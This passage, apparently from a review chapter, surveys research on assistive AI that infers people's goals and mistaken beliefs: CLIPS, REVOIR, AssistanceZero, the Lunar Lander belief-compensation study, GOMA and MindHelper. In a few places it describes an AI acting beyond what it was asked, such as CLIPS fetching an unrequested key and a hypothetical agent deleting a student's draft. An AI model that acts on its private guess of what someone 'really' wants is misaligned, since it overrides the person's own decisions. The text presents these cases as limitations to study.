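GPT-4V's poor performance is weak evidence of how language models would do today. It reasoned soundly about what keys are for but misread the picture, inventing key labels and failing to see which gems were behind which doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a written description of the maze might have helped it considerably.

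A more serious limit is that no one in the tests needed help. The researchers wrote the instructions, modelling them on exchanges they had seen in exploratory studies, and a program played the person giving them. The results show that CLIPS can recover the goal of someone whose planning and speech roughly match its model, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for a tired person in a real kitchen.

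### When the person doesn't fit the model

Like the food-truck model, CLIPS needs a complete list of goals, which becomes impractical as the number of possible goals grows. If the list leaves out the person's actual goal, CLIPS will still favor goals on the list, because their probabilities must add up to 1. For example, if the person wants the red key for its own sake but the list contains only gems, CLIPS will confidently pick a gem for her.

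CLIPS also needs a cooperative speaker whose requests belong to a sensible plan. The maze version allows for people who prefer to leave more of the work to the robot, but it can't handle every kind of poor planning. In one puzzle, the person's moves were an inefficient way to get the gem she wanted, and CLIPS inferred the wrong gem and acted on that inference without hesitation.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, rely on cooperation even more heavily. They identify a class of assistance games in which several moves serve the task equally well and the person can choose one that reveals her goal. An agent that expects her to do this knows the goal after a single step, while one that assumes she is only being efficient can't infer it from her choice among those moves. They demonstrate the method on a simple block-building task. It would help less with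 people who don't think about what their actions reveal.

Finally, CLIPS assumes that the person's beliefs are true. Both players always see the whole maze, and the program computes her plan from the actual maze. Suppose she asks for Door 2 because she thinks the yellow gem is behind it, but the gem has been moved. CLIPS will infer that she wants a gem that Door 2 does lead to, just as the agent in the two-cupboard example inferred coffee when the person wanted tea. An instruction can also rest on a false belief about what the robot can do, which work on expectation alignment addresses.

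### When a question is worth asking

CLIPS can't ask what the person meant. In the red-door example, an answer would let the robot take the 10-step route for blue and the 12-step route for green, an average of 10.7 steps instead of 13.3. Asking would therefore save about 2.7 steps on average. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that decides when an assistant built on a language model should ask the user a question. REVOIR doesn't need a fixed list of goals. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs them against the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. It asks only if the expected improvement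 is large enough to justify asking. A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty most, but that can produce questions whose answers don't change what the assistant does.

One test used cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, some simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. With those users, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, because answering at once and being corrected often took less effort. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think didn't have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, apparently using the extra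 reasoning to compose its answer.

REVOIR considers only one question ahead, and language models simulated all the users. Even at its best in the cooking test, it left about two fifths of the preferences unmet.

### From four gems to 10^400 houses

Laidlaw and colleagues studied assistance with a very large number of possible goals, using a version of the building game Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the house from what the person builds. The site has 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), so there are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

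PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned not to build. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which block she wants in each cell, so the assistant never has to list whole houses. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to choose a move.

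Training also required a simulated person. Models that assumed near-optimal building, including a noisily rational one, predicted real players badly and built much faster than those players did. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. This is direct evidence that the usual assumption of noisy rationality can poorly describe how people carry out a task.

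With that simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help built 3% and barely reduced the person's actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

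The game has no instructions in words, and the person has a blueprint, so she knows exactly what she wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by using written task descriptions as the hidden goals, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. AssistanceZero is also not guaranteed to play optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses that problem, including for a subclass of assistance games called communication games.

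### Intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

Commercial chatbots get ambiguous instructions on any subject, and their makers can't list the possible goals in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses this with written principles. The October 2026 revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, as well as their specific instructions, to use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. This context serves as evidence of the person's goal, as the person's moves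 do in CLIPS.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the new guidance on ambiguity. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, cover more than one reading where it can, and ask for clarification when needed. Opening Door 3 covers two readings of the instruction.

The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", a limit that CLIPS lacks. If a user may come to regret an angry email, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as her decision. CLIPS acts directly on its estimate of the goal, so it fetches a second key that nobody mentioned. That is harmless in a maze, but an assistant that made a second payment on the same reasoning could do real damage.

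These principles are aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests against an earlier version, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how well the models infer intent. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

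## The Lunar Lander study: helping a player who misjudges the physics

CLIPS misreads anyone whose plan rests on a mistake, whether about where things are, as with the swapped cupboards, or about what an action will do. A driver who brakes too late on ice knows where she wants to stop but misjudges what the brake will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied this second kind of mistake. Their agent estimates what a person believes the controls do, then makes the machine do what the person expected.

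Dynamics are the rules by which actions change the world, expressed as probabilities in an MDP. A person's internal dynamics model is their own version of these rules, which may be wrong. Many people's models are wrong in the same way. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic experiment on projectiles in which people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep moving.

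### How a wrong belief about the controls hides the goal

Suppose a player drives a hovercraft along a straight track with docks at 20 and 30 metres. The craft glides another 10 metres after she releases the throttle, but she thinks it stops immediately. She wants the nearer dock, so she releases the throttle at 20 metres and glides to the farther one.

An agent that assumes she knows about the glide will conclude that she wanted the farther dock. It gives that dock a probability of 0.9 if both docks were equally likely beforehand and players act on their beliefs 90% of the time, as in the two-cupboard example. The craft also comes to rest there, which seems to confirm the inference.

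Watching the player for longer makes this worse, because she makes the same mistake every time rather than random ones. If she makes five identical trips to the same dock, the odds in favour of the wrong dock rise to 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

An agent that allows for both beliefs avoids this false confidence, but it can't tell which belief the player holds. A player who wants the nearer dock and expects a dead stop behaves the same as one who wants the farther dock and knows about the glide. Reddy and colleagues solve this by having the agent first watch the player on tasks whose goals it already knows. If she is told to aim for the nearer dock and lets go at 20 metres all five times, the odds are the same 59,000 to 1, but now in favour of her expecting a dead stop. The agent can then interpret her actions correctly on later trips, when it hasn't been told her goal.

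### Fitting the physics the player believes in

The algorithm, which Reddy and colleagues call inverse soft Q-learning, applies this idea to tasks with many steps. It gives each action *a* in each state *s* a value Q(s, a), the total reward the player expects if she takes that action and then carries on sensibly. She chooses among the actions by the noisily rational rule:

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

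where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available to her. The Q-values depend on what she thinks her actions will do, through the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ from T of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a))

Here T is the dynamics, s′ is the next state, R is the reward for the step, and γ discounts later rewards, as in assistance games. V(s), the value of being in state s, is the value of the best action plus a small amount that grows as other actions get closer to it in value. With two actions worth 5 and 0, V is 5.01. If both are worth 5, it is 5.69. The equation is "soft" because V replaces the strict maximum that a perfect planner would use.

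Earlier methods set T to the real physics and solved for the reward. Reddy and colleagues fix the reward, which they know for the training tasks, and solve for T. They can't learn T the usual way, from records of which state followed which action, because those records show what happened, not what the player expected.

Instead, the program searches for a T and a set of Q-values that make the player's recorded actions as probable as possible, while requiring the Q-values to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Without that requirement, it could pick Q-values that fit every key press and have nothing to do with the physics or the goal. In practice, it enforces the requirement approximately, by minimising

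−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

where δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation and ρ sets how heavily a violation counts. When there are too many states to check them all, the program checks a random sample.

Several versions of T may still fit equally well. With only one training task, a flexible model can account for any key press as one that the player expected to carry her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets but a single T, because under one T the same key can't lead straight to every target.

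The study also narrows the answer with a prior that keeps the player's believed physics close to the real physics. Under this prior, she may confuse which action does what, but any outcome she expects is one that some real action could produce from where she is. The program then only has to learn which real action she thinks each key performs.

### Making the expected outcome happen

Once it has an estimate of the believed physics, the agent helps by replacing the player's actions. At each moment, it takes her key press, predicts what she expects to happen next, and executes the real action whose outcome comes closest:

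executed action = the a that minimises D_KL( T_believed(next state | state, her action) ‖ T_real(next state | state, a) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When the hovercraft player releases the throttle at 20 metres, she expects the craft to be still a moment later. The agent fires a reverse thruster, if the craft has one, to bring it as close to that state as it can.

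This rule doesn't depend on which dock the player wants, and it doesn't require a list of possible docks, as CLIPS would. The agent aims only for the next state she expects, and she still chooses the route and the destination. The agent does need an accurate model of the real physics. It will also carry out a bad plan, since it corrects only for her mistake about the controls.

### From simulated users to twelve players

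Simulated users let the researchers compare the estimated belief with the true one. The first of these users moved around a grid of 49 squares with the direction keys scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. The method recovered the scrambling more accurately with more training tasks. It did much better when the keys were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied from square to square. The prior towards real physics helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere and had mixed effects when it varied.

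Another simulated user steered a point with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but this user behaved as if the keys set the speed directly and there were no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around its target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm recovered exactly this belief, setting the inertia terms to zero. With help, the user mostly went straight to the target.

In the human study, 12 participants with an average age of 24 played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. After a short practice, each participant played 45 games with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

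The program could simulate the game's physics but had no formula for its rules. So the researchers drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and had the algorithm estimate how well each setting explained the play. Game speed had by far the largest effect on the fit. The participants played as if the game ran more slowly, and its forces were therefore weaker, than was the case. This fits the videos, in which players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

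With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. Reddy and colleagues plot these rates without listing averages, but both differences were statistically significant (F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, p < 0.0001 for each). The lander's average speed fell by 30%. Players also went from 18 to 84 actions a minute, and the researchers think this rapid switching between thrusters helped them keep the craft steady.

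Participants also rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are six of them.

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
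| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

Five of the six rises in agreement were statistically significant. The exception was the small rise for "My actions were carried out". Agreement with that statement did not fall, even though the agent was now replacing players' actions. The craft now did more of what players intended, but the help was far from complete, since the average player still leaned towards disagreeing with "I didn't crash".

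These results are stronger evidence that the assistance helped than that the agent correctly estimated what players believed. A player's beliefs about the physics can't be observed directly, so Reddy and colleagues infer that the estimate was good because the help worked. But the study compared this help only with no help, and a generic aid that slowed the lander might have produced some of the same improvement. The agent also helped each participant using a model fitted to earlier participants' games, and fitting the model to each player's own games later gave the same result. The players may all have shared one misconception, or the method may have been too coarse to detect differences between them.

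### Compensating without correcting

The agent makes the game behave more as the player expects without telling her that she has the physics wrong, so she has less reason to change her mind. Players rated their understanding of the physics higher with help, but the physics they felt they understood was partly the agent's doing. A player who then takes the controls alone still has the belief that made her crash. Some participants played with help first and without it afterwards, but the paper doesn't analyse whether the earlier help made them play worse alone.

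Compensation makes sense when a task moves too fast for explanations. Its weakness is that the agent assumes the player's belief stays the same. Suppose the hovercraft player works out that the craft glides, and starts letting go at 10 metres to reach the dock at 20. An agent that still assumes she expects a dead stop will halt the craft at 10. Although she now understands the craft, she misjudges what the agent will do, and nothing on the screen shows her the mistake.

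In his doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), Reddy describes a follow-up that changes what the player sees instead of changing her actions. In this version of Lunar Lander, players used a tilt indicator to keep the craft level. The algorithm learned from their mistakes that they underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the indicator by an amount fitted to each player to help her perceive the true tilt. In a driving game with delayed video, the same approach showed drivers a prediction of the current view instead of an outdated one, and they stayed on the road more.

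The exaggerated indicator reduced the average tilt across 12 players, though the evidence is weaker than in the 2018 study (F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < 0.05). Everyone played without help first, so practice may have contributed. Reddy argues against this explanation because performance stayed flat until the help began and then improved sharply. He acknowledges that although players flew better, he could not measure whether their beliefs had become more accurate.

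More recent work on assistive robot arms tries to show the user what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a user steering an arm towards a tissue, with a cup in roughly the same direction. If the robot helps along the most efficient path, the user can't tell which object it has inferred until the arm is well off course. The proposed robot instead moves in a way that makes its inference clear, so the user can correct it early. Other systems inform the person instead. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) selects objects to notify a person about, and *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) updates the user's model of a robot to match the robot's own.

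### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes

The hovercraft player's actions fitted two explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general and that no amount of observation removes it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the person's complete behaviour π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

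A planner p can produce the behaviour π whatever the reward. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For example, someone who makes tea every morning may like tea, or may hate it and consistently fail to avoid it.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs are almost that short:

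- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do in each state, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the worst option every time.

Reversing the signs of both parts of the correct explanation also gives a pair of nearly the same length, in which the person has exactly the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger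 for chocolate than for wine.

They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

Reddy and colleagues make such assumptions. In training, the agent is given the player's goal and assumes that she plans nearly as well as her understanding of the physics allows. Because only that understanding is unknown, the agent can infer it from her actions. Knowing the goals during training made a large difference in simulations. When the researchers used the learned physics to infer unknown rewards, they recovered the rewards accurately. A rival method that tried to learn the rewards and the believed physics together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

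The assumptions can still be wrong. If the player's real trouble is slow reactions, the algorithm can't represent that and may infer instead that she believes the game is slow. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because exact planning takes too much effort. The same help might work in all these cases, but telling a player that she has misjudged gravity would be no use if she already understands it and can't press the keys fast enough.

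Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's whole planner instead of only the physics the person believes in. To show the danger of assuming the wrong bias, they describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An agent that attributes the lateness to a love of short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

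In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a neural network first learned how simulated users planned on tasks with known rewards, and the program then used the network to infer unknown rewards. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from the network's inaccuracy was far larger than this gain. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend an approach between pure learning and fixed assumptions. Reddy and colleagues' method is even more restricted, learning at most seven physical parameters in its continuous tasks.

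### Inferring mistaken beliefs since 2025

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine-learning methods with economists' models of choice over time, which use nearly the same exponential formula. Economists, however, assume that the person chooses the best action, which looks random only because the observer can't see everything the person sees. Both fields still face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even so, the methods can be useful on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%.

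Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on what an observer can learn about an AI system's beliefs. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, and must now treat people whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but would lead it to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. Observers can still sometimes rule out some decisions in advance. The proofs assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed, so they don't apply to a person who misjudges the controls.

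Other researchers have built models that can represent more kinds of mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that the usual methods still assume people plan with the true dynamics, and uses inverse planning to estimate people's biases from their behaviour. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to infer people's beliefs from their actions, without labels for what they believed. Changing an inferred belief systematically changed the actions the model predicted, but that doesn't establish that people held those beliefs. Several of the paper's tests also involve only a single step and a few possible beliefs.

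*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, and treats them as the practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. Reddy and colleagues use such tasks to fit an explicit model of the player's beliefs, whereas this paper proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This avoids having to guess what kind of mistake people make. But the system has no separate estimate of what the person believes, which an agent would need in order to tell them what they have got wrong.

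## Household robots that correct beliefs about unseen changes

The Lunar Lander agent compensated for players' mistakes without telling them, which makes sense because a falling spacecraft leaves little time to talk. In a kitchen, there is usually time. If someone moves the salt while a person is out of the room, a robot that saw this can tell her, fetch the salt for her, or do nothing because she won't need it. To choose, the robot has to track both what she believes and what is true, and work out whether the difference affects what she is doing. This section covers beliefs about objects and events, not beliefs about what the robot itself knows or can do.

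Robots have done simple versions of this for some time. *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2019) describes robots that passed false-belief tests by working out what a partner could see from the partner's position. One of them also told its partner about important things the partner had missed. However, its programmers had specified in advance where it should assume unseen objects were.

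### Speaking only when the difference matters

In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) built belief tracking into the robot's planning so that the robot can foresee a person's false beliefs. Their main example is cooking pasta. The robot salts the water and turns on the stove. The person fetches the pasta and pours it in, but only once the salt is in the pot and the stove is on. The robot can't give the person orders, so it plans for each choice they might make.

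An earlier version of the planner assumed that everyone instantly knows about everything anyone does. The new version distinguishes observable facts, which people can see when they enter the room, from inferable facts, which they learn only by watching the action that caused them or by hearing about them. For example, a robot adds sugar to a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he is looking away. When he looks back, he can see that the cup is closer but not that the coffee contains sugar.

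In this model, a person's beliefs change when they act, when they are present while the robot acts, when they look around, and when the robot tells them something. At each step of the plan, the planner compares these beliefs with the facts. The robot speaks only if a difference is relevant, meaning that it changes which actions the person could take next or what one of those actions would do. To decide what to say, the robot lists everything the person has wrong and searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the remaining differences irrelevant.

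Suppose the person goes to get the pasta before the robot has done its part. When she comes back, she can see that the stove is on, but not that the water is salted. She would wait for the robot to add salt, and the robot, which has finished, would wait for her. The planner predicts this deadlock and has the robot tell her that the water is salted. If instead someone has moved the pasta into the kitchen without her knowledge, the robot says nothing, because she will see it there before she leaves to look for it.

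Favier and colleagues tested both planners on the pasta task and on packing boxes, with 512 starting situations for each. In 448 of the 512, the person's beliefs differed from the robot's. The old planner found a workable plan 21.8% of the time, and the new one always did. About 62% of the new planner's plans had the robot say something. In many other cases, the person could find out what mattered by looking.

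The perfect score shows that the plans are logically sound, but nobody carried them out, so it doesn't show that they work with people. The planner assumes that the robot always knows the truth and tracks the person's beliefs without error. The plan would fail if a person walked past the stove without noticing it was on. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for speaking is also short-sighted. The robot corrects every relevant difference immediately, without checking whether the person's mistake would do any harm. A later planner, in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024), still corrects relevant false beliefs through communication, but also lets the person start the exchange by asking.

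### How GOMA chooses between asking, telling and silence

Often the robot doesn't know everything either. It may have seen the plates but not the forks, while the person has seen the forks but not the plates. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, present a method for this situation, whose name stands for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment. At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It updates its own belief about where things are, using what it sees and what the person tells it.
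2. It estimates the person's goal from her actions and messages, with the help of a language model.
3. It updates a set of guesses about what she believes, allowing for what she could have seen and what the robot has already told her.
4. For each fact it is confident about, it works out what she would do next if she knew that fact, and compares this with what it expects her to do now. For each fact she may know, it makes the same comparison for its own plan.
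5. It subtracts a fixed cost for speaking and picks the option with the highest value.

The values in the last step are

value of telling = D_KL(her plan if she knew ‖ her plan now) − C

value of asking = D_KL(robot's plan if it knew ‖ robot's plan now) − C

value of silence = 0

where C is the cost of speaking. D_KL is the measure of difference that the Lunar Lander agent used to compare outcomes, applied here to the probabilities of the next action.

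Under this comparison, the robot mentions only facts that bear on the goal. A fact that wouldn't change anyone's plan has a difference of zero, so mentioning it has a value of −C and silence is better. The robot therefore doesn't have to make all of the person's beliefs about the house match its own, which would take a very long conversation. Once the robot has chosen a message, GPT-4 puts it into ordinary English.

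### One exchange about plates and forks

In one published example, a person asks for help and the robot infers that she needs two plates and two forks. It then sees her open the fridge. The robot knows the plates are on the coffee table, so it tells her, and she goes there to pick one up.

The following invented numbers show how the calculation could produce this remark. The penalty for speaking is 0.5, and the robot is still looking for the forks, which it thinks she may have seen.

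| What the robot could do | Next action as things stand | Next action with the information | Difference | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her where the plates are | She tries the fridge (40%), the cabinet (40%) or the coffee table (20%) | She tries the fridge (2%), the cabinet (2%) or the coffee table (96%) | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| Tell her where the salmon is | As above | No change | 0 | −0.50 |
| Ask her where the forks are | The robot tries the drawer (50%) or the dishwasher (50%) | The robot tries the drawer (98%) or the dishwasher (2%) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
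| Say nothing | – | – | – | 0 |

The robot tells her about the plates. It then assumes that she knows, so repeating the message would be worth −0.50. Its best option is now to ask about the forks. If the penalty for speaking were 0.7, it would still mention the plates but would look for the forks itself.

The calculation measures how much a plan changes, not how much it improves. Learning that the plates are on the left shelf rather than the right can change the person's next action as much as learning that they are upstairs rather than downstairs. GOMA would score both messages equally, although the second saves much more time. Ying and colleagues use this measure because a message's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate directly. The measure also scores an outdated message as highly as a correct one.

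### GOMA in Overcooked and VirtualHome

Ying and colleagues used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which the two players were in separate rooms and couldn't see each other's progress. Hot food cooled if it was ready too early, so the players had to coordinate their timing. A program played the role of the person, and the assistant could report its own progress or ask about the person's.

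With GOMA, the pair finished in 47 steps on average, and a person working alone would have needed about 45% more. The researchers also added up steps, messages and penalties for cold food, so lower totals were better. The total was 58 for GOMA, 65 for an assistant that never spoke, and 72 for one that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked for updates.

In VirtualHome, the simulated household from the CLIPS tests, the pair had to find objects and put them away or lay them out. Over 25 scenarios with a simulated person, GOMA's teams took 20 steps on average, and the person alone would have needed about 56% more. One rival assistant, which mentioned objects at random, sent 5.4 messages per task, most of them irrelevant, and did only slightly better than a silent assistant. Another rival, the language-model-based CoELA, spoke only about its own part of the job. When the person asked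 it to help find a fork, it announced that it had found one, but it never told her what it had seen of the things she was looking for.

Twelve people then played the person's part, once alone and once with each of the four assistants. GOMA was again the fastest. The assistant that mentioned objects at random was no longer better than the silent one, because people stopped paying attention to it. The simulated person had kept listening, so irrelevant remarks had done less harm in the simulation. The participants also felt that only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals by the same method. Evidently, a useful remark both gives people information and shows them what the assistant has inferred.

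The study was small, with twelve participants and no physical robot. GOMA also initially treats every possible belief as equally likely, and the published examples concern people who don't know where something is. The trials are therefore better evidence about filling gaps in people's knowledge than about correcting firmly held false beliefs. Someone who is certain that the plates are in the fridge might not believe the robot, but GOMA is built on the assumption that she will.

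### Reading a false belief from a video

GOMA works with labelled objects and, in VirtualHome, a fixed list of possible goals. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, can do the same job from visual input. They made 590 scenarios in two household simulators.

In 390 of these, someone has a false belief. For example, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model has to describe what happened, infer what Alice wants and believes, and list the actions a robot should take. The annotators' answer is to take the apple out of the fridge and bring it to her. Alice's search suggests both that she wants the apple and that she doesn't know where it is. When a video doesn't show where the object went, the right response is to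 tell the person that someone has moved it.

The other 200 scenarios involve unstated goals. A person who puts a carrot on a chopping board and starts searching probably wants a knife. A person whose lights go out while he is reading may be looking for a candle. Some scenarios include a wheelchair user or a child who can't reach something.

Nine trained participants did the same task as the models. The first two columns below show how similar in meaning each answer was to the annotators' answer, out of 100. The last column shows the percentage of the annotators' actions that the answer included.

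| | Beliefs | Decision | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 26.3 |
| Model trained on MindPower | 46.5 | 47.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 34.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 |

People matched only about a quarter of the annotators' actions, so the scoring evidently gives no credit for a lot of sensible help. For example, calling out "It's in the fridge" would correct Alice's belief but match none of the listed actions. Still, the models were scored the same way, and the general-purpose ones did far worse than people. The trained model had an advantage because it had learned how the annotators answer from other MindPower scenarios.

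Many of the models' mistakes came from guessing a person's intentions from the type of room. In a kitchen, a model might conclude that a person was about to clean the kitchenware when she was looking for something that someone else had taken. Writing down beliefs and intentions first more than tripled GPT-4o's action score, to 2.9 from 0.9 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.8 with no reasoning, but 2.9 is still very low.

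Open-source models did much better on the scenarios with dialogue, and sometimes scored above the human participants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models reason well about beliefs and goals expressed in words, but struggle to infer them from a scene. There were 87 dialogue scenarios, and only a fifth of all scenarios were for testing, so the dialogue result probably rests on fewer than 20 conversations. It does fit with language models' progress on written tests. According to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), they now solve the classic false-belief stories, partly through a general mechanism for detecting divergence that isn't specific to beliefs. But a household robot has to notice for itself who left the room and what moved, which are stated in a story.

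### Waiting until the belief gets in the way

MindPower shows the model a complete video and always requires it to help. A real robot would also have to decide when to help, and most of the time nobody needs it to. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds this decision. The model watches events as they happen and can act at any point, and its actions change what happens next.

Under MindHelper's rule, the robot should intervene only when a person's false belief stops them from making progress. If David is wrong about where the apple is but is busy with something else, the robot should leave him alone. Once he goes looking for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the fridge.

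The models erred heavily towards doing nothing. GPT-5.4 intervened at the right time in 11% of the episodes that called for it, and stayed silent in 99.5% of those that didn't. It completed the task in only 3.8% of episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro never intervened at the right time. OneThinker, a model designed for reasoning about video, never intervened. It therefore scored 100% for staying silent and averaged 50% across the two measures, which shows that the average can overstate how useful an assistant is.

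Zhang and colleagues also built MindClaw, a system that keeps one record of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are. A controller chooses whether to update these records, reason about the person, act or do nothing. MindClaw intervened at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that needed an intervention, with almost no unnecessary interventions, and completed the task in 14.4%. Without the belief records it completed none. This is good evidence that explicit belief records help, but MindClaw still failed most of the time, and there is no human score for judging how hard the episodes are.

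The choice of language model for the controller mattered much less. GPT-5.5 chose the right operation 90% of the time and the far smaller Qwen3-4B 89%. But doing nothing was often the right choice, and when it wasn't, the models scored 64% and 61%.

MindHelper's rule avoids pointless interruptions, but it makes the robot wait until the person is in difficulty. The pasta planner would have the robot mention the salt before the person had waited for it. Some false beliefs also cause harm without delaying anyone. The barista in AutoToM's test story doesn't know that her pitcher now contains almond milk. She would make the drink without any trouble, so a robot waiting for signs of difficulty wouldn't warn her, and a customer with a nut allergy might drink it. GOMA's comparison suits this case better because the barista would reach for something else if she knew about the almond milk.

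### Knowing what a partner believes and acting on it

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured literal theory of mind (answering questions about a partner's beliefs) and functional theory of mind (acting on those beliefs) on the same tasks. Teams made up only of language models worked in a simulated house. Each agent could enter only some rooms, had some private information and could send only a few messages. For example, one agent might open a fridge in a room its teammate can't enter, and the teammate needs to know that the fridge is open.

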